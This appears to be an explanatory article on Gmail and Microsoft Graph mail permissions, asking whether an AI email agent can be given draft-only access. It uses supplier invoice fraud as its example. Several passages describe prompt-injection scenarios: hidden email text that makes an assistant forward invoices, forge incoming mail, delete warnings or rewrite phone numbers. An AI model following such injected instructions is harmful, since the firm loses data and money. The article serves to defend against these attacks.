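# Draft-only and send permissions in the Gmail and Microsoft Graph mail APIs

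## How apps get permission to use a mailbox

An email agent is a program that uses an AI model to read someone's mail and act on it, for example by sorting messages or writing replies. It reaches the mailbox through an application programming interface (API), a set of calls that a mail provider offers to outside software. Google offers the Gmail API, and Microsoft offers Microsoft Graph, which covers Outlook mail along with calendars, files and other data. A user or an administrator has to grant the agent permission before it can use either API, and the provider decides which permissions are available.

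A draft stays in the mailbox until someone sends it. An agent has draft-only access if it can create and edit drafts but cannot send them. Microsoft Graph has a permission that gives roughly this level of access, but every Gmail permission that Google describes as managing drafts also allows sending.

### A supplier's new bank details

Suppose a small firm connects an AI assistant to the mailbox it uses for accounts. A regular supplier emails to say it has changed banks and asks the firm to update its records. The assistant prepares a reply thanking the supplier and saying that the firm has updated the details and will send the next payment to the new account.

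The email may be honest, but invoice fraud usually begins with one like it. The Irish Times' *Businesses lost almost €20m to online fraud over last two years* (2026) quotes Niamh Davenport of the Irish banking federation explaining that the email asks only for a change of bank details, and that the firm loses money later, when it pays a real invoice from the supplier into the fraudster's account. The average loss was €22,000. In Britain, individuals and businesses made 3,657 reports of such diverted payments in the 2025/26 financial year, according to Report Fraud's *Criminals steal £101 million through Payment Diversion Fraud*. The criminals often write from the supplier's hacked email account, so a correct sender's address doesn't prove that the email is genuine.

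The assistant's reply tells the fraudster that the change went through, though it moves no money itself. It also makes the matter look settled to any colleague who opens the thread, so nobody thinks to phone the supplier. Phoning is the check that works, and the National Crime Agency's *NCA and NatWest launch campaign to protect against Invoice Fraud in business* advises calling a number the firm has used before, because criminals can intercept or divert email. If the assistant instead writes back to a hacked account to ask whether the request is genuine, the fraudster will answer that it is. If the firm pays the wrong account, the real supplier may still demand the money, as Mondaq's *Supplier Invoice Fraud* warns in a note on English law.

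If the assistant only saves the reply as a draft, someone at the firm can read "we have updated your details" and pick up the phone before the reply is sent.

### How OAuth grants access

Apps once needed a user's password to get that user's data from another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that Google and Microsoft both use, lists the problems this caused. The app had to store the password, typically as plain text, and the password gave it access to far more than it needed. To revoke one app's access, the user had to change the password, which revoked every other app's access too. OAuth instead gives the app a token, a string that grants limited access for a limited time.

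The developer of the firm's assistant first registers the app with the provider and receives an identifier and, if the app runs on a web server, a secret. When the firm's owner connects the mailbox, the assistant sends the owner's browser to the provider's sign-in page with a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission that an app requests and that the mail provider checks on every call. Microsoft usually calls it a permission.

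Under the standard, the provider defines the scope names, and each name on that list adds a further range of access. No name removes access, so a developer who wants everything in a scope except one operation cannot request exactly that. The developer can only look for a narrower scope among those the provider has published.

The owner signs in on the provider's page, so the assistant never receives the password. A consent screen then shows the requested scopes, which a user or administrator accepts or refuses. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the user approves each scope individually, so an app can receive fewer scopes than it requested. Microsoft's screen lists the permissions and gives information about the app's publisher. In both cases the owner is deciding about scopes, and the list doesn't include how the developer plans to use them. If one scope covers both drafting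 and sending, the owner cannot allow drafting and refuse sending.

Microsoft also divides permissions into delegated and application permissions. A delegated permission lets the app act for a signed-in user, within the limits of what that user may do. An application permission lets the app act without a signed-in user, by default across all mailboxes in the organisation. Normally only an administrator can grant an application permission. An assistant that works on one person's mail does not need one.

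After consent, the provider sends a short-lived code back through the browser, and the assistant's server exchanges it for an access token, which it includes with each call. Microsoft's access tokens last about an hour. For work that continues while the owner is away, the provider can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant uses to get new access tokens; Microsoft's refresh tokens typically last 90 days. The provider also lists the scopes the owner granted, and Google tells developers to check that list and turn off any feature that lacks the permissions it needs. Hardt allows a refresh token to produce only tokens with the same scope as the original grant or a narrower one. If the owner later wants the assistant to send mail and the first grant didn't include sending, the assistant has to go back to the consent screen.

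The provider then checks the scope whenever the assistant makes a call. If the assistant tries to send a message with a token that covers only reading, the server should return the status code 403 (forbidden) with the error "insufficient_scope", according to a companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012). The response is the same whether a bug, a deceived model or a thief produced the call.

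The companion standard describes bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the assistant's token allows sending, anyone who copies it can send mail as the owner, and restrictions in the assistant's own code won't prevent this.

### What a draft is to a mail server

A draft is a stored message with an identifier. Google's *Create and send draft emails* describes a Gmail draft as an unsent message with the label DRAFT. To create one, an app composes the message in the standard email format, encodes it and passes it to the drafts.create call. Gmail cannot edit a stored message, so each revision replaces the whole message. The draft keeps its identifier, but the message inside gets a new one. A separate call, drafts.send, sends the draft. Gmail then deletes the draft and creates a new message with the label SENT.

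Outlook works in much the same way. It gives a saved draft an identifier, marks it with the isDraft property and by default keeps it in the Drafts folder until a later call sends it. Microsoft Graph also has a sendMail action that creates and sends a message in one step, so an app can still send mail if its developer blocks only the call that sends drafts.

Saving a draft is reversible because it changes nothing outside the owner's mailbox, and the owner can rewrite or delete it. Nylas, a company that sells email APIs to developers, says an unwanted draft takes one click to discard. After an email is sent, the supplier or the fraudster has a copy, which remains even if the firm deletes its own.

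This applies more to new drafts than to existing ones. Updating a Gmail draft destroys its earlier text, and Google's *Gmail API . users . drafts* says the delete call removes a draft immediately and permanently, without moving it to the trash. An assistant with permission to manage drafts could therefore erase a message the owner had half written. A careful developer would let the assistant change only drafts it had created, or keep a copy of the old text.

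### Least privilege and prompt injection

The usual rule for choosing permissions is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on computer security. *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) quotes their rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Microsoft tells developers to follow the principle. Google asks them to choose the most narrowly focused scope possible and adds that users agree more readily to limited, clearly described access.

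The assistant only needs to read the supplier's email and draft a reply for someone to check. Under least privilege, it should therefore be unable to send email, even if the developer is sure it never would.

Another reason is the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in an email or document that an AI model wrongly follows as an instruction. The supplier's email might contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the firm's last ten invoices to another address. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that nothing in this process inherently separates the developer's instructions from the contents of an email. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent such attacks,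 and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

The same article relays a rule of thumb that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. By this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to send mail in the firm's name, because the stranger cannot.

The bank-details fraud, though, doesn't require prompt injection. The email simply lies to whoever handles the accounts, and an assistant that believes the lie will write a reply that complies, without disobeying anyone. A filter for hidden instructions would find none. Removing permission to send keeps that reply inside the firm and also stops the assistant from forwarding the invoices.

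### Where sending can be stopped

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, describes a similar case. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail through a plugin that can also send it, and a malicious email causes the model to forward sensitive information to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by using a read-only scope, using a plugin that can only read mail, or requiring the user to review every draft and press send. Each remedy stops the message at a different point and requires the firm to trust different people.

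If a token's scope does not cover sending, the provider refuses any call to send mail. The firm has to trust that the provider enforces the scope as described and that whoever approved the consent screen granted nothing wider. It does not have to trust the model or the developer's code, because the call fails even if both go wrong. The protection covers only that token, so an older token with wider scopes left on the same server would undo it. It also depends on which scopes the provider offers. OWASP's read-only scope suits an assistant that summarises mail, but the firm's assistant has to write drafts, so it needs a scope that permits only drafting.

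**The software around the model.** The token may well allow sending, but the developer prevents the model from using that permission. The simplest way is to leave sending out of the tool list, the set of actions that the software offers to the model. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, written for Android developers, advises this if the model does not need to send email, and Nylas advises it for agents that only label and draft. The firm then has to trust the developer and every component that can reach the token. For instance, if the model has a general tool for running commands, an injected instruction could make it find the token on disk and call the mail API directly.

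A broker deals with that problem. It is a service that holds the token outside the assistant and carries out only the mail operations it has been set to allow. In this case, it saves drafts at the assistant's request but rejects requests to send them. As long as the model and the rest of the assistant's code cannot get the token, they cannot send anything even if they misbehave. The firm still has to trust the broker's code and the people who run it, because the broker itself can send mail.

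Instructing the model to "never send email" is much weaker than either of these measures, because it leaves the decision with the model. OWASP advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out the action rather than rely on a language model to judge what is allowed.

**A person's approval** means that the owner reads the reply and decides whether to send it. This is the only one of the three that can catch a reply that is permitted and well written but wrong. To catch it, the owner has to see why "we have updated your details" is a problem and know to phone the supplier. Someone who has approved thirty routine replies that day may well approve this one too.

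An agent doesn't need permission to send if the owner opens the draft in Gmail or Outlook and sends it there. If the owner instead clicks a send button in the agent's own app, the app holds a token that can send, and the owner is trusting its developer to wait for the click and to send the text that was on the screen. Gmail does not guarantee that the app sends that text, because a drafts.send call can include a new message that replaces the stored draft.

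## Gmail scopes: permission to draft includes permission to send

For Google's servers to block the firm's assistant from sending its reply, Gmail would need a scope that allows drafting but not sending. Gmail has 14 scopes, and Google publishes a machine-readable description of the API that lists which ones each call accepts. The table below uses the 13 April 2026 revision of that description and covers the eight scopes that matter most for an email agent.

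| Scope | Read mail | Create a draft | Send a draft | Send a new message | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers only | No | No | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drafts, permanently |
| gmail.send | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.insert | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drafts permanently; other mail to the trash |
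| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anything, permanently |
| Add-on compose scope | No | Yes, when the user interacts with the add-on | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Drafts, permanently, on the same condition |

The full name of the last scope is gmail.addons.current.action.compose. Add-ons are small programs that run inside Gmail's own pages.

An app with only gmail.compose can open and search every draft in the mailbox, including those the owner wrote, but it cannot read received mail. To fetch the supplier's email or the invoice attached to it, an ordinary app needs gmail.readonly, gmail.modify or mail.google.com. With gmail.metadata, the assistant could see the sender and subject line, but not the request to change bank details, which is in the body. It also couldn't use Gmail's search queries.

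According to Google's scope guide, gmail.modify does not allow immediate, permanent deletion of messages. Drafts are an exception, because the call that permanently deletes them accepts gmail.modify. Permanently deleting any other message requires the mail.google.com scope, which Google asks developers to request only if their app needs to delete messages immediately and permanently.

### Comparing drafts.create with drafts.send

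Most calls accept several scopes, and a token needs only one of them. The drafts.create call accepts four:

- gmail.compose
- gmail.modify
- mail.google.com
- the add-on compose scope

The drafts.update and drafts.send calls also accept these four scopes. Google's developer reference pages, *Method: users.drafts.create* and *Method: users.drafts.send*, both omit the add-on scope, so their lists still match.

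The assistant's token needs at least one of those four scopes to create a draft, and each of them also permits drafts.send. Adding another scope can't remove that permission, because scopes only add access, so no combination of Gmail scopes lets an app call drafts.create but not drafts.send.

Even if Google removed gmail.compose from the scopes that drafts.send accepts, the assistant could still send its reply by copying the draft's text into a new message and calling messages.send. That call sends a new message without saving a draft first, and it accepts all four scopes as well as gmail.send.

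An assistant with the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose scopes could carry out an injected instruction to forward the firm's invoices, because those scopes would authorize every call to Google's server.

Google's scope guide, reference pages and release notes give no reason for combining drafting with sending. The closest they come is a March 2015 entry in the *Gmail API release notes*, which announces separate scopes for labels and for inserting messages. Google explained that these would better protect users and suit apps that don't need full access to a mailbox, an argument that would also support a scope for drafts alone. Google added another narrow scope, gmail.metadata, in November 2016. In April 2026 it released a preview of a Gmail MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The announcement gives creating drafts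 and labelling messages as examples of what an agent could do with it. The release notes up to May 2026 include no draft-only scope.

One guess is that Google had ordinary mail programs in mind, where the same person writes and sends each message, and saw little use for a draft-only permission.

### Sending without drafting or reading

Gmail does allow an app to send mail without being able to draft it. An app whose token has only the gmail.send scope can send new messages, but it cannot read the inbox or list or create drafts. A thief who copied the token could email the firm's customers in its name, but could not read its invoices or learn from the mailbox which customers owe money. An injected instruction could not make the agent forward old mail either, because the agent cannot fetch it from Gmail.

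The gmail.send scope alone does not authorise drafts.send, the method for sending a saved draft. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft*, the documentation for a tool that uses this method, states that the tool needs gmail.compose or gmail.modify instead. A developer might want one service to write drafts and another, holding only gmail.send, to send the approved ones. The sending service would have to get the text another way and send it as a new message. The original would stay in the Drafts folder, where someone might later send it again.

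Google also reviews apps more closely when they request gmail.compose, which it classes as restricted, than when they request gmail.send, which it classes as sensitive. In *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a support thread from the integration platform Pipedream, a user asks for an action that saves an email as a draft instead of sending it. Pipedream's main Gmail app could already send email, but the person replying explains that it could not offer a draft action because it did not have access to gmail.compose. They were surprised that Gmail considered creating a draft more sensitive than sending an email.

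The gmail.compose scope covers everything gmail.send does and also lets an app read, replace and permanently delete drafts, so it makes sense for Google to review it at least as closely. Because Google offers no scope for creating drafts alone, a developer who wants only to save drafts must request a more powerful scope than one who wants only to send. If Google did offer a drafts-only scope, it could reasonably put it in a lower class than gmail.send.

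### How developers misread gmail.compose

Google describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails." Knit's *Gmail Scopes*, a guide from a company that sells integrations to developers, describes it as "Create and open email drafts" and mentions sending only under gmail.send.

It is easy to mistake gmail.compose for a draft-only scope, because "compose" suggests writing and the separate gmail.send scope suggests that the others don't cover sending. Google's Java sample for creating a draft requests gmail.compose, so a developer who copies it sees the scope used only for drafting. The sample is correct, since no other scope that drafts.create accepts would suit it better, but nothing in it indicates that the resulting token can also send.

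A developer who relied on Knit's description could build the firm's assistant with gmail.compose, write no code for sending, and tell the owner that Google prevents the assistant from sending mail. The owner might then see no need for other safeguards. The assistant would send nothing until a bug, an injected instruction or a stolen token led to a call to messages.send, which would succeed. The developer might also later request gmail.send to add a send button, even though gmail.compose already allows sending.

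Reviewers can make the opposite error of assuming that an app can't send because its list of scopes doesn't include gmail.send. Any of five scopes allows sending: gmail.send, gmail.compose, gmail.modify, mail.google.com and the add-on compose scope.

### Could gmail.insert create a draft?

The messages.insert call is the only candidate for draft-only access enforced by Gmail's scopes. It places a message directly in the user's mailbox without sending it. According to Google's *Method: users.messages.insert*, the call accepts the gmail.insert scope, which none of the sending calls accept. An app might be able to use messages.insert to put a message in the Drafts folder without calling drafts.create. If so, an assistant with only gmail.readonly and gmail.insert could read mail and write drafts, but Google would reject any attempt to send.

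Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether it would work. The release notes for 18 March 2015 say that messages.insert "lets you set SENT and DRAFT labels". However, Google's guide to labels says that DRAFT cannot be applied manually and that Gmail adds it automatically to drafts created through the API or in Gmail itself. Older documentation for Google's client software, *gmail v1.users.labels*, also says that users cannot apply or remove SENT or DRAFT. These statements could all be true if the restriction applies to messages already in the mailbox and the release note refers to labels set at insertion, but Google doesn't say so.

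A Gmail draft also has its own ID, separate from the ID of the message inside it, and messages.insert returns only a message. The inserted reply might therefore appear in the Drafts folder but fail to open as an editable draft.

The From line could cause a different problem. An older copy of Google's labels guide says that Gmail applies the SENT label to an inserted message if the user's own address is in the From line. A reply to the supplier would normally have the firm's address there. If Gmail still works this way, the reply could appear in the sent mail, and a colleague would reasonably assume the supplier had received it.

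A developer could test whether gmail.insert alone is enough to create a draft by requesting a token with only that scope, inserting a reply with the DRAFT label and looking for it in Gmail. The test should include editing the message, sending it by hand and checking that it arrives. Even if this worked, it would be a weak basis for a product, because Google's current guide appears to rule it out and Google could change the behaviour.

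Even in a working version, the assistant could not correct a reply it had saved, because the calls that update and delete drafts do not accept the gmail.insert scope. It would have to insert another reply and leave the owner to work out which was current.

More seriously, messages.insert bypasses most of Gmail's scanning and classification, and the app supplies the whole message. A hijacked assistant could use it to forge an incoming email in which the supplier appears to confirm the new bank details. The forgery would never leave the firm's mailbox, but the owner might well check there before paying. Replacing gmail.compose with gmail.insert would therefore stop the assistant from sending mail to others but allow it to plant fake mail for the owner to find.

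### What the add-on scope and IMAP allow

Google's *Scopes*, a guide for add-on developers, lists the add-on compose scope under the heading "Create new drafts" and does not mention sending. Elsewhere, Google describes the same scope as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails when you interact with the add-on." This second description matches the API description, which lists the scope under both drafts.send and messages.send.

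The scope does limit when an add-on can act. If the firm's assistant were an add-on, the owner would open the supplier's email and click a button to request a reply. Gmail would pass the add-on details of that click, including a temporary access token, and the add-on would use the token to build a draft. According to Google's guide to composing drafts, Gmail then opens the draft in its standard compose window, where the user can edit and send it.

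In that arrangement, the owner sees each reply before it goes out and sends it from Gmail. Reading the open email requires another add-on scope, gmail.addons.current.message.action, which gives access to the message's content when the user interacts with the add-on. Google places both scopes in its lowest class. A firm that wants help only when someone asks for it can grant much less access with these two scopes than with gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, which cover the whole mailbox at any time.

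The compose window is part of the add-on's design, though, and the scope does not require it. Going by Google's lists, an add-on could call messages.send when the owner clicks "draft a reply". The owner would still have to trust the developer not to do that, but only while using the add-on. An assistant that prepares replies overnight could not use this scope, because nobody would be there to click.

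Some developers connect to Gmail through IMAP, an older protocol that mail programs use to read and organise mail. IMAP's APPEND command stores a message in a folder, and Google compares messages.insert to it. Software that used only IMAP could save a reply in the Drafts folder but could not send it, because IMAP leaves sending to a separate protocol, SMTP.

Choosing IMAP to avoid sending would leave the firm with a more dangerous token than one limited to gmail.compose. The *Gmail API Scopes Reference* from EmailEngine, a company whose software connects apps to mailboxes, explains that the company's IMAP and SMTP setup requires "the full scope". This scope, mail.google.com, covers reading, sending and permanent deletion. Anyone who obtained the token could ignore IMAP and call messages.send.

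### The narrowest scopes for three agents

The firm's assistant needs to fetch messages and attachments and to create drafts. It should request gmail.readonly for the reading and gmail.compose for the drafting, since each is the narrowest scope open to an ordinary app that covers the job. The gmail.modify scope covers both jobs and puts only one item on the consent screen, but it would also let the assistant move received mail to the trash, change its labels and insert messages, none of which it needs to do to reply to a supplier.

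Both options allow sending, but with two separate scopes the owner can approve gmail.readonly and refuse gmail.compose. The assistant could then show its suggested reply in its own window for the owner to copy into Gmail, and Google would block any attempt to send. The drawback is that the owner would not find a finished draft in the right conversation.

Suppose the firm also wants an agent that writes payment reminders from its accounting records and emails them to customers. This agent needs only the gmail.send scope. Nylas' scheduled sending, which holds a message until a chosen time, uses the same scope, according to the company's *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*.

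The agent cannot see customers' replies, so it could keep sending reminders to someone who has already disputed the invoice, unless a person or another system records the reply. It also cannot use Gmail's profile call to look up the address of the mailbox it is sending from, because that call doesn't accept gmail.send. It can get the address from the owner or through a separate Google scope, userinfo.email. Adding gmail.readonly would solve both problems, but one token could then read the firm's mail and send it anywhere.

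If the assistant also files mail, for example by moving the supplier's email out of the inbox or labeling it "Bank details: check by phone", it needs gmail.modify. The gmail.labels scope lets an app create, rename and delete labels, but not apply them to messages. The call that applies a label accepts only gmail.modify and mail.google.com. Since gmail.modify also lets the assistant read, draft and send, it doesn't need gmail.readonly, gmail.compose or gmail.send as well. It should not request mail.google.com, which also allows permanent deletion, because filing never requires that.

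Even an agent that only sorts incoming mail needs gmail.modify, which also allows it to send email as the owner. If fixed rules are enough, the developer could instead request gmail.settings.basic, which lets an app create Gmail filters that label mail as it arrives. Filters can't replace an agent that has to read each message and decide where it belongs, and they carry a risk because they can forward mail to another address.

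## Microsoft Graph permissions: drafting without sending

Microsoft Graph has separate permissions for drafting and sending mail. Mail.ReadWrite covers creating and editing drafts, Mail.Send covers sending, and neither includes the other. If the firm keeps its accounts mailbox in Outlook, it can grant the assistant only Mail.ReadWrite. The assistant can then save a reply to the supplier, but Microsoft's servers will block it from sending one. The table shows which permissions each call needs.

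| Call | Effect | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| POST /me/messages | Creates a draft | Mail.ReadWrite |
| POST /me/messages/{id}/createReply | Creates a draft reply | Mail.ReadWrite |
| POST /me/messages/{id}/createForward | Creates a draft that forwards a message | Mail.ReadWrite |
| PATCH /me/messages/{id} | Edits a draft, or some properties of other messages | Mail.ReadWrite |
| POST /me/messages/{id}/send | Sends a saved draft | Mail.Send |
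| POST /me/sendMail | Creates and sends a new message | Mail.Send |
| POST /me/messages/{id}/reply | Writes and sends a reply | Mail.Send |
| POST /me/messages/{id}/replyAll | Writes and sends a reply to everyone | Mail.Send |
| POST /me/messages/{id}/forward | Forwards a message | Mail.Send |

The requirements are the same for work accounts, personal Microsoft accounts and apps that run without a signed-in user. For sending a saved draft, Microsoft accepts Mail.Send and marks the space for more powerful alternatives "Not available". Someone reviewing a Gmail agent has to look for any of five scopes that allow sending, whereas for these Graph calls the reviewer looks for one name. (A few permissions outside the table can also cause mail to leave a mailbox.)

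The person giving consent can also see that Mail.ReadWrite doesn't cover sending. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, by the engineer Tobias Asböck, reproduces Microsoft's description of the permission, which ends with "Does not include permission to send mail."

### Replying to the supplier with Mail.ReadWrite alone

Suppose the only mail permission in the assistant's token is delegated Mail.ReadWrite. The assistant can fetch the supplier's email because Mail.ReadWrite includes reading. It then calls createReply with the text "we have updated your details". Graph returns 201 Created and the new message, with isDraft set to true and a link that opens the message in Outlook on the web.

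The owner should check the draft's recipient as well as its text. Microsoft's *message: createReply* tells developers to send a reply to the original email's reply-to address, if it has one, and not to the From address. A fraudster who has forged the supplier's address but cannot open the supplier's mailbox can easily use a reply-to address to receive the answer. The owner can notice the unfamiliar address in the draft before anything goes to it.

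The assistant can also correct its draft. Microsoft lets an app change a single property, such as the subject, while Gmail requires the app to replace the whole message.

If a bug or an injected instruction makes the assistant call send on the draft, Graph should return 403 and leave the draft where it is, because the token doesn't include Mail.Send. Calls to sendMail or reply should fail in the same way. The instruction to forward the firm's last ten invoices would fail if the assistant used forward, but createForward would work, so a hijacked assistant could fill the Drafts folder with invoices addressed to the attacker. They would stay there unless someone sent them, but an owner hurrying through a queue of drafts might send one.

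The refusal follows from Microsoft's documentation. Horacio Crespo described a related error in *Create draft message*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. An app that could read and send mail got an "Access is denied" error when it tried to create a draft. Adding Mail.ReadWrite solved the problem, which shows that permission to send doesn't include permission to draft. It doesn't prove that permission to draft excludes permission to send, but a developer can check that in a minute by calling send with the assistant's real token.

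### Sending with Mail.Send alone

The firm's other agent, which emails payment reminders from accounting records, needs only Mail.Send. Microsoft explains that when an app calls sendMail, Outlook creates a message in the sender's Drafts folder, copies the text into it, saves it and returns 202 Accepted. Most of the remaining work happens after that response. Because Microsoft's server creates this short-lived draft, the app needs no permission to manage drafts.

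The 202 response means only that Microsoft has accepted the request, and it contains no message or message ID. Microsoft notes that delivery still depends on Exchange Online's limits, so a reminder agent that records "customer notified" at this point could be wrong.

Unlike gmail.send, Mail.Send also lets a program send drafts that another program has saved. A developer could run a drafting service with Mail.ReadWrite and a separate sending service with Mail.Send, and pass the sending service the ID of each draft that the owner approves. The ID has to be current, because Outlook by default gives a message a new ID when someone moves it to another folder. But the drafting service can change the text until the draft is sent, and the sending service cannot read the draft to check that the text is still what the owner approved.

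### The rest of the mailbox

Mail.ReadWrite lets an app read, change and delete mail throughout the mailbox, but not send it. Moving the assistant from Gmail to Outlook therefore lets a developer prevent it from sending mail, but requires giving it permission to delete the firm's correspondence.

The assistant needs to read the supplier's email anyway, so the extra risk comes from its permission to change and delete mail. Suppose the real supplier hears about the fraud and writes to say that its bank details have not changed. A hijacked assistant could delete that warning, or mark it as read so that nobody opens it. The firm would then pay the fraudster even though the assistant had never sent a message.

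Microsoft accepts only Mail.ReadWrite for creating a draft, so an assistant gains nothing by also requesting Mail.Read, which covers reading without changes. This requirement is least suited to an agent that writes payment reminders as drafts for someone to check, because the agent must have access to all the mail even though it has no reason to read any. A developer could limit what the agent can see by using Mail.Send instead, but would lose the human check.

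In *Mail.Write permission granularity* (July 2021), the developer poiuytrez asked Microsoft for a Mail.Write permission that would let an app create messages without reading the mailbox, and described Mail.ReadWrite as "way too large". poiuytrez cited Google's gmail.insert as an example of what Microsoft could offer. The request still has the status "New" and no comments. One unanswered post is weak evidence of demand, but the complaint is correct, and Microsoft's reference still lists nothing narrower.

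Microsoft separates permission to send mail from mailbox access for software that connects through IMAP. According to Topedia, the IMAP permission, IMAP.AccessAsUser.All, has the same description as Mail.ReadWrite, including the statement that it does not allow sending. Microsoft can therefore stop an IMAP program from sending Outlook mail while letting it write drafts, but the program has the same access to the rest of the mailbox as one with Mail.ReadWrite.

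### Changing mail that has already arrived

The reference page for editing messages marks the body, subject and recipients as "Updatable only if isDraft = true". In practice, Mail.ReadWrite has until now been enough to change messages that were no longer drafts, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* (2026). The article points out that this causes a problem for legal searches and compliance checks. An organisation cannot rely on its mailboxes as a record of what people wrote if an app can rewrite old mail.

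It is a problem for the firm as well. An owner who phones the supplier to check new bank details will probably take the number from the signature of an older email. A hijacked assistant could replace that number with the fraudster's. The owner would then reach the fraudster, who would confirm that the details are genuine.

On 24 March 2026 the Exchange team announced that it would close this gap, in Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Their reasoning was that a received message should stay as it arrived except for things like its read status and flags, with exceptions for specialised uses such as security tools that identify suspicious mail. An app that wants to change the sensitive properties of a message that isn't a draft will need one of three new permissions:

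- Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, a delegated permission for the signed-in user's mail
- Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.Shared, a delegated permission that also covers shared mail the user can open
- Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.All, an application permission for all mailboxes

The permissions already exist, but Microsoft will start enforcing the restriction on 31 December 2026. Until then, an app with Mail.ReadWrite can still alter the old signature.

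The sensitive properties, which the reference page says can be changed only in drafts, include the subject, body, recipients, reply-to addresses and internet message ID. After enforcement begins, Mail.ReadWrite will still let an app mark received mail as read, flag it, categorize it and change its importance. The app will also still be able to delete mail, so the hijacked assistant could remove the email containing the phone number, though it could no longer swap the number.

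An assistant that only writes drafts doesn't need any of the new Mail-Advanced permissions, because Mail.ReadWrite will continue to cover drafts. Thomas Mechelke, a product manager at Microsoft, wrote in a reply under the announcement that the new permissions include everything Mail.ReadWrite does, and advised developers to use them only in code that changes non-draft messages. None of them permits sending, and *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, an entry in an online catalogue of Graph permissions, rules it out in the same sentence used for Mail.ReadWrite. All three need consent from an administrator, who should ask which received messages the developer means to rewrite if a drafting assistant requests one.

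### One mailbox or all of them

The permissions described so far are delegated. If the firm's accounts address is a shared mailbox that several people open, the assistant needs Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, which covers the user's own mail and any shared mail they can access. It doesn't allow sending either.

The application version is also called Mail.ReadWrite, but it lets an app read and write items in any mailbox in the organisation, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission*. At the firm, that would include the owner's and the payroll clerk's mail, although the assistant's job concerns only supplier invoices. An assistant working overnight on one mailbox doesn't need the application version, because a refresh token lets it keep its access while the user is away. The application version makes more sense when an agent serves many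 mailboxes and no single user could sign in for all of them.

Exchange Online, which stores the mail, has a system for limiting such an app to chosen mailboxes. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can grant an app permission directly in Exchange and attach a scope to the grant. "Scope" here means a set of mailboxes, not an OAuth permission. This system replaces Application Access Policies.

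To set it up, the administrator first defines the set of mailboxes, using a filter or an administrative unit (a named group within the organisation's directory), and then assigns the app a role over that set. PnP, a project that publishes tools for Microsoft 365 administrators, lists "Application Mail.ReadWrite" and "Application Mail.Send" as separate roles, so an administrator can still allow drafting without sending. An agent with only the first role, over only the accounts and purchasing mailboxes, could write drafts only in those two, but it could also do everything else there that Mail.ReadWrite allows. PnP also lists a role named "Application Mail Full Access", which an administrator should not assign to a draft-only agent.

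An administrator can easily add a narrow Exchange role that restricts nothing. Administrators normally grant Graph permissions in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's service for accounts and sign-in, and a grant there covers every mailbox. Microsoft describes the Exchange grants as independent of the Entra ones, so an app with a narrow Exchange role keeps any broad permission it has in Entra. *Role-based access control*, a setup guide from the legal software maker Relativity, also warns that the app's token carries all the permissions assigned to the app in Entra, regardless of its Exchange roles. The administrator therefore has to leave Mail.ReadWrite out of the Entra grant, or remove it if it is already there. Similarly, if someone granted Mail.Send in Entra for a test and forgot to remove it, an app meant only to draft mail could also send it.

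This system may not support the Mail-Advanced permissions yet. In the comments on Microsoft's announcement, two administrators asked whether they could use Exchange roles to limit these permissions to particular mailboxes, and Mechelke's reply didn't address the question.

### When an administrator has to approve

Since late 2025, employees in many organisations have needed an administrator's approval to connect a drafting assistant. Microsoft made the change in stages, through a consent policy that it maintains and updates itself. In summer 2025 it began requiring an administrator's consent for outside apps that access files and sites. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended the rule to mail, calendars, chats and meetings, with a rollout from late October to late November. The rule covers Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and the permissions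 for the IMAP and POP mail protocols. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that contacts, people and tasks permissions would follow in June and July, so an assistant that looks up suppliers in a shared contact list needs approval for that too.

These rules apply to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for a new tenant (an organisation's area within Microsoft's cloud). Organisations with their own policies keep them. Consents given before the change remain valid. An assistant that someone at the firm connected in September 2025 still has its access, and an administrator may never have reviewed that access.

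In a small firm, the owner may well be the administrator, in which case the rule adds little more than a second sign-in. In a larger firm, employees need a way to request approval. Microsoft advises organisations to turn on a workflow that sends these requests to an administrator, because users otherwise have no way to make them.

A second Microsoft policy, also on by default, exempts six popular mail programs: Apple Mail, Spark, eM Client, Thunderbird and two Android mail apps. An AI assistant from a new company gets no such exemption. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that an August 2026 revision replaced the six programs' application IDs with strings such as 00001111-aaaa-2222-bbbb-3333cccc4444. Administrators should not paste these strings into a policy, because they look like placeholders and an earlier copy of the page used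 the one quoted here as the ID of something else.

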